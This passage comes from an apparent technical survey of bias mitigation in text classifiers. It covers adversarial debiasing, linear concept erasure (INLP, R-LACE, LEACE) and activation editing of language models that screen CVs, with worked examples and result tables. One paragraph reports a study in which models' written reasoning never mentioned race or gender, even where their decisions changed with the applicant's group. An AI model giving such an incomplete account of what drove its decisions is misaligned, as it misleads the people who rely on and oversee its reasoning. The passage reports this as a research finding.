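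The comments also provided a partial exception, since the median bias against identity terms fell modestly without pretraining or with random noise added to the pretrained embeddings. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall. Accuracy also dropped, from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining and to between 80.4% and 93.1% with noise, so neither change is a practical remedy.

However, pretraining can also introduce bias. When Steed and colleagues deleted every identity term from the fine-tuning comments, the pattern of bias in pretrained RoBERTa stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The model labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic. In a model without pretraining, the same deletion produced a pattern unrelated to the original one. An association can therefore come from either pretraining or the labelled texts even when it is missing from the other, so removing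 only one source may change little.

Steed and colleagues also balanced women and men within each occupation, but the gaps changed little, whereas Han's and Chen's teams had narrowed them by rebalancing. One likely reason is that Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, the clues that balancing neutralizes most directly. They also relied partly on correlations, which measure whether the pattern of gaps stayed the same and would not change if all the gaps shrank in proportion.

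### Cleaning the encoder or changing the training data

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared Sent-Debias with changes to the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and measured gaps by gender, race and religion. They applied Sent-Debias before fine-tuning in one version and after it in another. In a third, they rewrote the training comments instead, so that each group appeared in the same sentences.

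The gaps were largest for religion, where the researchers compared comments about Christians with comments about Muslims and Jews. The table shows the TPR gap in percentage points, with the AUC in brackets:

| Method | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 (0.847) | 6.3 (0.830) | 16.0 (0.851) |
| Sent-Debias before fine-tuning | 9.4 (0.837) | 8.4 (0.833) | 10.0 (0.843) |
| Sent-Debias after fine-tuning | 0 (0.507) | 0 (0.447) | 0 (0.523) |
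| Rewritten training comments | 1.1 (0.848) | 1.1 (0.837) | 0.3 (0.873) |

Applying Sent-Debias before fine-tuning narrowed the TPR gap in five of the nine combinations of encoder and attribute and widened it in four, about what chance would produce. Applying it after fine-tuning closed the gap for religion, but only by making the scores nearly random.

Rewriting the comments worked much better for religion and gender and slightly raised the AUC. For race it widened the TPR gap in two of the three encoders, for example from 1.1 to 3.8 points in RoBERTa. The comparison also favours this method because the researchers built the test set with the same word swaps as the training set. The results are therefore closer to a counterfactual gap than to a gap on real comments. These two gaps can differ greatly. Before any debiasing, RoBERTa's TPR gap for race was 12.7 points on the original test comments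 and 1.1 on the balanced ones, while its gap for religion was 3.0 on the original and 16.0 on the balanced.

Elsafoury and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed a correlation between intrinsic measures and gaps in the classifier because their test sets were unbalanced, and that the sentence templates used by Steed and colleagues can distort measurements. On a balanced test set, they found that scores from CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether an encoder finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its counterpart, rose with all three kinds of gap they tested. But scores from SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences, fell as the gaps rose, and a third measure gave inconsistent results. These correlations rest on very few data points, because the study covered only three encoders and three attributes. And since two measures of supposedly the same bias had opposite correlations with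 the gaps, a developer would still have to test the classifier to find out which measure to trust.

### When debiasing carried over

Training an encoder on a related task can have a more lasting effect than editing its embeddings. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a two-stage procedure. A developer first fine-tunes the encoder on one or more labelled tasks with a training objective that reduces bias, then replaces the output layer and fine-tunes the encoder on a different task in the ordinary way. Experiments with hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference showed that the first stage could reduce bias in the later classifier.

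The procedure could suit an organisation that distributes an encoder to many developers, since it needs the group information only once. Steed and colleagues consider the result compatible with their own, because it too suggests that fine-tuning can overwrite associations from pretraining. If so, a second round of fine-tuning on skewed texts could overwrite the improvement, so developers who receive such an encoder still need to measure the group gap on their own task. Another option is to remove the protected attribute from the embeddings of the task's own texts, using a projection fitted to those embeddings instead of to a list of word pairs.

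## Training against an adversary that predicts the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing tries to remove the protected attribute from the encoder's embeddings while the encoder learns the task. Developers train a second network, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the embeddings, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. They need the attribute label for every training text, but not for the texts the finished classifier will process. In experiments, the method has often narrowed the gap between groups but rarely removed the attribute from the embeddings. Training can also be unstable.

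### The objective and one training step

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied the method to text. An encoder *h* turns a text *x* into an embedding. From this embedding, a classifier *c* predicts the label *y* and an adversary *a* predicts the protected attribute *z*. The encoder and the classifier minimise

*L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − λ *L*(*a*(*h*(*x*)), *z*)

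while the adversary minimises its own loss, *L*(*a*(*h*(*x*)), *z*). The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer, and λ sets how much weight the encoder puts on hiding the attribute. If an attribute has two equally common values, an adversary with no useful information gives each a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69.

Training changes each number in a network according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The adversary's loss should fall when the adversary changes and rise when the encoder changes. A gradient reversal layer between the two achieves both in one pass. It leaves the embedding unchanged on the way to the adversary and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. One training step then runs as follows:

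1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into embeddings.
2. The classifier predicts the labels, the adversary predicts the attributes, and the program calculates both losses.
3. The program updates the classifier to reduce the task loss and the adversary to reduce the adversary's loss.
4. The program adds the task gradient to the reversed gradient from the adversary and updates the encoder with the sum.

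Suppose the embedding is a single number, equal to 1 for a happy tweet in African American English (AAE). The adversary gives AAE a probability of 73%, and the classifier gives "happy" a probability of 62%. Raising the number would raise both probabilities. The gradient is −0.19 for the task loss and −0.27 for the adversary's loss. With λ = 1, the encoder receives a gradient of −0.19 + 0.27 = 0.08, so training lowers the number, which makes the dialect harder to detect but also lowers the probability of "happy". With λ = 0.5, the sum is −0.05, and training raises the number. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the encoder can often store sentiment in those that carry little information about dialect.

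### Giving the adversary the prediction

The adversary can also work from the classifier's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, choose its input to match the fairness requirement:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the classifier's score.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the score and trains only on examples that deserve the favourable outcome.

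When groups have different base rates, even a perfect score gives some information about the group, so an adversary that receives only the score will penalise it. If the adversary also receives the true label, a perfect score adds no information about the group. Only errors that differ between groups can then improve the adversary's predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the update rule. If *g* is the gradient of the task loss and *k* the gradient of the adversary's loss, both for the classifier's weights, they update these weights with

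*g* − proj(*g*) − α*k*

where proj(*g*) is the part of *g* that lies along *k*, and α plays the role of λ. Without the projection, a step that improves the classifier could also help the adversary.

They tested the rule on US census data, with a logistic regression that predicted who earned more than $50,000 and an adversary set up for equalized odds:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
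|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

With adversarial training, accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps between men and women were small enough to be due to chance. But almost all of the reduction in the true positive rate gap came from the model correctly identifying fewer high-earning men. Most of the reduction in the false positive rate gap came from the model wrongly labeling more women as high-income. A developer should therefore report each group's rates as well as the gap.

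### Why hiding the attribute costs accuracy

If an embedding contains no information about the group, any classifier that uses only the embedding must label every group equally often. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of such a classifier:

error(A) + error(B) ≥ |*p*(A) − *p*(B)|

where *p* is a group's base rate. The proof is short. If the classifier flags a share *q* of each group, it must be wrong on at least |*p*(A) − *q*| of the texts about A and |*p*(B) − *q*| of those about B. These two distances cannot add up to less than the distance between the base rates.

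Suppose there are 1,000 comments about each of two groups, A and B, and 200 of those about A and 100 of those about B are toxic. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity might flag 150 in each group. At best, it catches 150 of the 200 toxic comments about A, and all 100 about B along with 50 harmless ones. The error rate is then 5% for each group, and the two rates add up to 10 points, the minimum possible under demographic parity. The true positive rate (TPR) is 75% for A and 100% for B, so hiding the group completely produces a TPR gap of 25 points.

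Hiding the attribute reduces accuracy more when the attribute and label are more strongly correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons, 14% of the women and 89% of the men were surgeons. If the embedding hid gender completely, the error rates for women and men would add up to at least 75 points, so at least one of them would be 38% or more.

Partial hiding costs less, because the bound falls by whatever gap in labelling rates remains. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a neural network with an adversary that received its last hidden layer:

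| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Gap in high-income labels | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap in labels and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly narrowed the gap further. The gap in error rates barely changed at any weight. Zhao and Gordon proved that hiding the group helps to equalise error rates if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar for both groups. They say error rates improved so little because the census data does not meet these conditions.

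The result also depends on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no embedding can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier on every possible mix of examples. An organisation that distributes a debiased encoder therefore cannot certify it for all later uses.

### What happened in the first experiments on text

Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict the star rating of English reviews on the website TrustPilot, using 10,000 reviews from each of five countries. They added an adversary for each of three attributes: the author's age group, gender and country. The macro-level quality of the ratings hardly changed, with an F1 of 40.1 before and 40.2 after. The table shows how often the adversaries were right on test reviews:

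| | Age | Gender | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the largest group | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary training | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Three adversaries | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |

The researchers did not report whether the predicted ratings were equally accurate for each group. They did report accuracy by group for a second task, labelling each word's part of speech. The gap in accuracy between text by authors over 45 and text by authors under 35 fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points, and accuracy rose for both groups, although the dataset had only 600 sentences.

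*Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) identified a weakness in the figures for the reviews. Li and colleagues measured leakage with the same adversary they had used in training, so they may have overestimated how well the encoder hid the attributes. The encoder had learned to defeat that particular network, and a different one might still predict the attributes.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this. They trained a recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment, with labels from emojis, or whether a tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age group. Every label and attribute was evenly balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker,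 to recover the attribute from the embeddings.

| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversary | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries ended training at about 50% accuracy, as if the attribute were gone. When the task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, but an attacker with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%. On tweets that neither network had seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. Encoders trained without an adversary also stored race, gender and age, even though the data was balanced so that these attributes didn't help predict the task labels.

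A likely reason for the difference is that the encoder changes at every training step. The encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, whereas an attacker can train on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out simple memorisation of the training tweets as the cause, because attackers also succeeded on embeddings of those tweets. They found that the tweets from which attackers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words. Such words may appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry about race.

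### Stronger and more varied adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 to as many as 8,000 units, raising λ, and using several adversaries at once. Each approach helped in some settings, but none worked best in all of them or removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries reduced leakage to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and 54.1% for gender. Making the adversary deeper, restarting it at intervals, and starting its training early brought no further improvement.

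The remedies did worse on skewed data, where 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group. Leakage was 73.5% with ordinary training and 60.6% with one adversary of the standard size. With larger adversaries, it was 64% to 69%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

Several adversaries may all learn the same clues, since they differ only in their random starting weights. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty to prevent this:

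λ(diff) Σ ‖*H*ᵢᵀ*H*ⱼ‖² over all pairs of different adversaries *i* and *j*

*H*ᵢ contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary *i*. The penalty is zero when these outputs are orthogonal across adversaries, so it pushes each adversary to predict the attribute in a different way.

The training tweets had the same skew between dialect and sentiment as in the rebalancing experiment, but the test set was balanced. The classifier had two trained layers on top of DeepMoji, a pretrained encoder that stayed fixed. The table gives averages over ten runs, with leakage measured by a linear classifier. INLP is a form of linear erasure, which the next section explains.

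| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Leakage, embedding | Leakage, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

One adversary more than halved the TPR gap. Adding two more made little difference until the researchers added the penalty, which also cut the variation in the TPR gap between runs from 3.5 to 1.8 points. Even with the penalty, the FPR gap was almost 25 points. Accuracy rose because dialect predicted sentiment in the training tweets but not in the test tweets. On new texts with the same skew as the training data, hiding dialect would remove a useful clue and could lower accuracy.

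### Instability and the choice of λ

Adversarial training has no single loss that should fall steadily, so its failures can be easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy" because poor settings quickly make training diverge. Their model often settled near demographic parity when they wanted equalized odds. It improved when they raised α, the weight on the adversary's loss, with the square root of the number of training steps while lowering the learning rate.

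The useful range of λ differs between set-ups. Li and colleagues used 0.001, and Han and colleagues chose 0.8. As Han and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to about 1, both gaps shrank and accuracy rose, but above about 16 the model became more biased again. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment task, λ = 3 increased the leakage of race from 56.0% to 60.2%, and with λ = 5 the classifier never did better than guessing. Using too many adversaries had a similar effect. With five, the classifier stayed at chance on the main task for five passes through the data, and with ten it could not learn the task at all.

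A developer can watch for several signs of failure:

- Task accuracy stays at chance, which suggests that λ is too high or there are too many adversaries.
- The adversary is right much less than half the time on a balanced attribute. The information is still there, since reversing its answers would reveal the attribute.
- The adversary is at chance but a fresh attacker is not.
- Runs with different random starting weights give very different gaps.

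Training the adversary more often can help it keep up with the encoder. In their later work on balanced training, Han and colleagues trained the adversary for up to 60 passes through the data for each pass of the main model and kept the version that did best on validation data. This slows training, and searching over λ multiplies the training time.

### Leakage is a poor guide to the group gap

Han and colleagues' results on tweets suggest that a method can greatly reduce either leakage or the group gap without reducing the other much. Diverse adversaries reduced the TPR gap by almost three quarters, while leakage from the embedding fell by only one point. INLP reduced leakage by 19 points but the TPR gap by only a fifth.

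Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, systematically studied the relationship between leakage and the gap in TPR on Twitter sentiment and on occupations. They compared methods that hide the attribute, including INLP and diverse adversaries, with methods that adjust the training data or loss to equalise errors, and with a model that uses the attribute openly. They also developed a contrastive learning method that draws together the embeddings of texts with the same label and mixes those of different groups. It hid the attribute best, but across all the methods they found no correlation between the two measures.

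One reason to expect this is that an embedding can contain the attribute in a form that the classifier's output layer ignores, which gives high leakage and a small gap. A classifier can also rely heavily on the little information that remains, which can give low leakage and a large gap. And if base rates differ, even complete removal can create a TPR gap, as in the example with 150 flags per group. Elazar and Goldberg proved that complete removal guarantees equalized odds in their balanced data, but their experiments never removed the attribute completely.

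The relationship between leakage and discrimination may depend on the data and the measure. *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) found that the two rose together on census data. A developer should still judge adversarial debiasing by each group's error rates on real texts. Leakage matters in its own right when an organisation shares embeddings and wants to protect the writers' privacy.

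More recent results on BiasBios support the same conclusion. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial fine-tuning with two projection methods, INLP and SUP, and with three methods that train small adapters in BERT. DAM combines task adapters with debiasing adapters, and ConGater adds gates that let the operator adjust the strength of debiasing. FairNVT, the paper's own method, trains one adapter for the task and one for gender, adds random noise to the gender adapter's output and penalises differences in labelling rates.

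| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 76.8% | 2.1 | 58.4% |
| INLP | 76.4% | 1.7 | 51.9% |
| SUP | 77.2% | 2.1 | 74.3% |
| DAM | 80.3% | 2.2 | 60.6% |
| ConGater | 82.4% | 1.9 | 59.0% |
| FairNVT | 80.6% | 1.6 | 52.8% |

Adversarial fine-tuning cut leakage by 41 points but did not change the demographic parity gap. Its accuracy varied by 2.4 points between runs, compared with at most 0.5 for the other methods. The treated models were more accurate than the untreated model, but this is weak evidence that debiasing helps, because the untreated model scored about ten points lower than the untreated model in Han and colleagues' rebalancing experiment on the same dataset.

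Tang and colleagues did not report TPR gaps for the biographies. Demographic parity is a poor substitute because even a perfect classifier would violate it on this data. MABR, the adversarial method that needs no group labels, narrowed the TPR gap on BiasBios.

An experiment in *FairNVT* separates the two effects more clearly, using a classifier that detects smiling in face photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Adding noise alone reduced leakage from 98.9% to 54.2%, but the demographic parity gap went from 14.1 to 14.8 points. Penalising the gap alone reduced it to 8.6 points and left leakage at 98.9%. The low leakage also depended on the attacker receiving only one noisy embedding per photograph. That attacker was right 52.1% of the time, but averaging 50 noisy versions raised this to 92.5%.

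## Erasing the protected attribute by linear projection

Linear erasure removes the protected attribute from the embeddings of a trained encoder. The developer fits a projection that deletes the directions a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, and leaves the encoder unchanged. As with adversarial debiasing, only the training texts need attribute labels. Unlike hard debiasing, which uses word pairs, linear erasure finds the directions from these labelled texts.

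### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Subtract from every embedding *x* its component along the classifier's weights *w*.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none does better than always guessing the largest group.
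4. Retrain the output layer that predicts the task label.

The second step uses the formula

*x′* = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

After the projection, *w*·*x′* is zero for every text, so the first classifier gives them all the same score. The vectors for which this product is zero form the classifier's null space.

Suppose the average embedding is (2, 1) for women's biographies and (1, 0) for men's, and the classifier has weights (3, 4). For the women's average, *w*·*x* is 10 and *w*·*w* is 25, so the step subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The men's average becomes (0.64, −0.48). The two averages still differ, so a second classifier can tell the groups apart, and the procedure needs another round.

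Ravfogel's team tested INLP on BiasBios with a logistic regression that predicted occupation from one of three representations. They did not fine-tune the encoders. The gap in true positive rate (TPR) is the root mean square over occupations, in percentage points.

| Representation | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
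| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| fastText word embeddings | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

INLP halved the gap for BERT, but it removed 300 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell by almost six points. With fastText embeddings, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.90 to 0.43. With averaged word embeddings, De-Arteaga and colleagues had only lowered the correlation to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns, which stayed in the biographies when INLP was used.

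INLP lowers accuracy more when the data are more skewed. One test on tweets varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. At 50%, INLP cut the TPR gap from 19 to 16 points and accuracy from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it cut the gap from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

### Finding a single direction

INLP removes the direction that best predicts the attribute in each round, which is not necessarily the one whose removal does most to prevent prediction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the latter with a method called R-LACE. They treat the problem as a minimax game between a predictor θ and a projection *P* that may remove *k* directions:

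min over θ, max over *P* of Σ *L*(θ·*Px*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the protected attribute of text *i*. The predictor minimises its loss *L*, and the projection maximises it. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the search difficult. R-LACE therefore allows such averages during training and alternates small updates to θ and *P*.

The table shows results for BERT on BiasBios. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

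| Encoder | Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| Frozen | INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| Frozen | INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP | 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 |
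| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 |

On the frozen encoder, removing one direction with R-LACE left linear classifiers unable to predict gender, and occupation accuracy hardly changed. On the fine-tuned encoder, both methods also hid gender, but the TPR gap fell by one point or less, about as much as it varied between runs. Yin and colleagues got a similar result when they compared MABR with INLP and R-LACE. One possible reason the gap fell so little is that fine-tuning on skewed biographies has already moved some female surgeons' embeddings towards those of other occupations, and deleting a gender direction does not move them back.

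### A formula instead of a search

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a formula in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

Equal averages suffice because a linear classifier's score is *b* + *w*·*x*, where *x* is the text's embedding. A group's average score is therefore *b* + *w*·(the group's average embedding), so groups with the same average embedding have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over several scores is at least as large as the loss at their average. Ignoring the text and always giving the common average score would therefore do at least as well as the classifier. Equal averages are also necessary, because if they differ, a logistic regression can lower its loss by using the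 difference.

Many projections satisfy the condition. In the example above, deleting the direction (1, 1), in which the two averages differ, is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed words' nearest neighbours less.

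LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the option that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. For an attribute with two values, its formula reduces to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − [ Δ·Σ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) / Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ ] Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two group averages, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. If the example has equally many women and men, *μ* is (1.5, 0.5). The fraction in brackets is ½ for the women's average and −½ for the men's, so both move to (1.5, 0.5).

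On frozen BERT embeddings of BiasBios, LEACE reduced the TPR gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, so a developer who retrains the output layer should measure the gap afterwards.

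### Equal averages overall and within each occupation

The TPR gap compares women and men in the same occupation, but LEACE equalises their average representations over all occupations together. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute are associated, an edit cannot equalise the averages both overall and within each label without removing all linear information about the label.

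The earlier example of nurses and surgeons shows the conflict. In that example, 14% of the women and 89% of the men were surgeons. Suppose a linear "surgeon" score averages 0 for nurses and 1 for surgeons of either gender. The average is then 0.14 for women and 0.89 for men, and LEACE makes these two averages equal. If surgeons still score 1 point higher than nurses of the same gender, women's scores must rise by 0.75 relative to men's, so female nurses score 0.75 higher than male nurses on average.

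He and colleagues tested LEACE on images, using four encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes. With every encoder, classifiers could still predict the erased attribute among images with the same task label. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task label instead. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost through LEACE. TC-LEACE removes up to one direction per label, so BiasBios could require removing 28.

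INLP used a similar idea in 2020. In each round on the biographies, it trained the gender classifier on one randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable across the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, for example. This may partly explain why INLP halved the gap even with a retrained output layer.

### Recovering the attribute after erasure

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. If every man's embedding is 0, while half the women's are −1 and half are 1, both groups average 0. A nonlinear classifier that uses the distance from 0 would identify everyone's gender correctly.

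Experiments with real embeddings confirm that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the protected attribute after linear projection. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90%. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise feeding the edited embeddings only to a linear classifier, such as a network's output layer.

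Even an output layer can reveal the attribute if there are more than two labels. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) explains that choosing the highest of several linear scores is nonlinear. In the example with embeddings of −1, 0 and 1, a classifier that scores three labels as −*x*, 0.5 and *x* would give all the men the second label and all the women the first or third.

If the edit comes earlier in the network, later layers can turn the remaining information about the protected attribute back into a form that linear classifiers detect. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the input to later layers. This removes the linear information at each layer, but nonlinear information can still pass through.

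Researchers have also tried to erase nonlinear information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes it gradually and tracks how much task accuracy is lost at each step. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a new embedding from which a second network can reconstruct the original if it is also given the person's gender. A penalty makes the new embedding statistically independent of gender, while the reconstruction objective requires it to preserve everything else.

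On BERT embeddings of BiasBios, this method kept occupation accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%, close to chance. Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it used the occupation labels. The theoretical guarantee assumes that everything else in a text is independent of gender, but in biographies occupation and gender are correlated.

Erasing gender from an embedding does not necessarily make it neutral. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of women's biographies and turned the altered embeddings back into text. Human readers judged 66% of these texts to be about men, compared with 11% of the originals, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. The model that generates the text may default to "he" when the embedding contains no information about gender, but a classifier could have a similar default.

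### Editing language models that screen job applicants

A large language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer, so it has no single embedding to correct. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited all of these activations in models that decided whether to interview an applicant. They used real CVs from the information technology sector and changed the names to signal a Black or White, female or male applicant. They measured bias as a counterfactual gap, the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs.

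All prompts included one of four instructions against discrimination. In simple prompts, these kept the racial gap in four open models below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group.

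To find the race and gender directions, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short synthetic scenarios. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, divided each number by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to a direction *u* of length 1. During screening, they changed every activation *v* to

*v′* = *v* − Σ (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

with one term for race and one for gender, where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of *v*·*u*. If these averages are 1 and 3, every activation gets the value 2 along that direction. Setting it to 0 instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Because of the division by standard deviations, this edit does not make the group averages exactly equal, so LEACE's guarantee does not cover it.

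The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the CVs omitted names but mentioned membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The directions came from scenarios without these cues, so the edit affected more than the models' response to names.

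Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. The experiment did not measure whether the models chose the best applicants, and its prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions. Success may also depend on the details of the edit. Karvonen and Marks report that another 2025 study, by Nguyen and Tan, cut the bias by about half by removing race information from two smaller models, but that the edit transferred poorly to other prompts.

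Later audits give reason to test for bias in both directions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that one model favoured White-coded and male-coded names. An edit towards the midpoint does not depend on which group a model favours. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied mortgage decisions and found that a model can treat applicants equally under a standard prompt while encoding race in its activations, and that changing those activations can alter its decisions. A company may therefore have a reason to edit its model even after a test finds no bias, but it cannot do so if it rents a closed model, because it has no access to the activations.

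## Changing the loss, the decision threshold or the rule for deferring to people

Linear erasure edits the embeddings. A developer can instead change the loss so that training penalizes gaps between groups, or keep the trained model and change how the site uses its scores. These methods can narrow the gap they target, but they often widen another, either in missed abuse or in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

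### Penalising the gap itself

The most direct method adds the gap to the ordinary loss *J*:

total loss = *J* + λ (*s*(A) − *s*(B))²

Here *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the average scores of harmless comments about groups A and B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the average score in place of the false positive rate (FPR) because the FPR changes only when a comment's score crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient for training.

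Suppose harmless comments about A have an average score of 0.35 and those about B have an average of 0.15. With λ = 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. Lowering the average for A reduces the penalty as much as raising the average for B by the same amount, so training can do either.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

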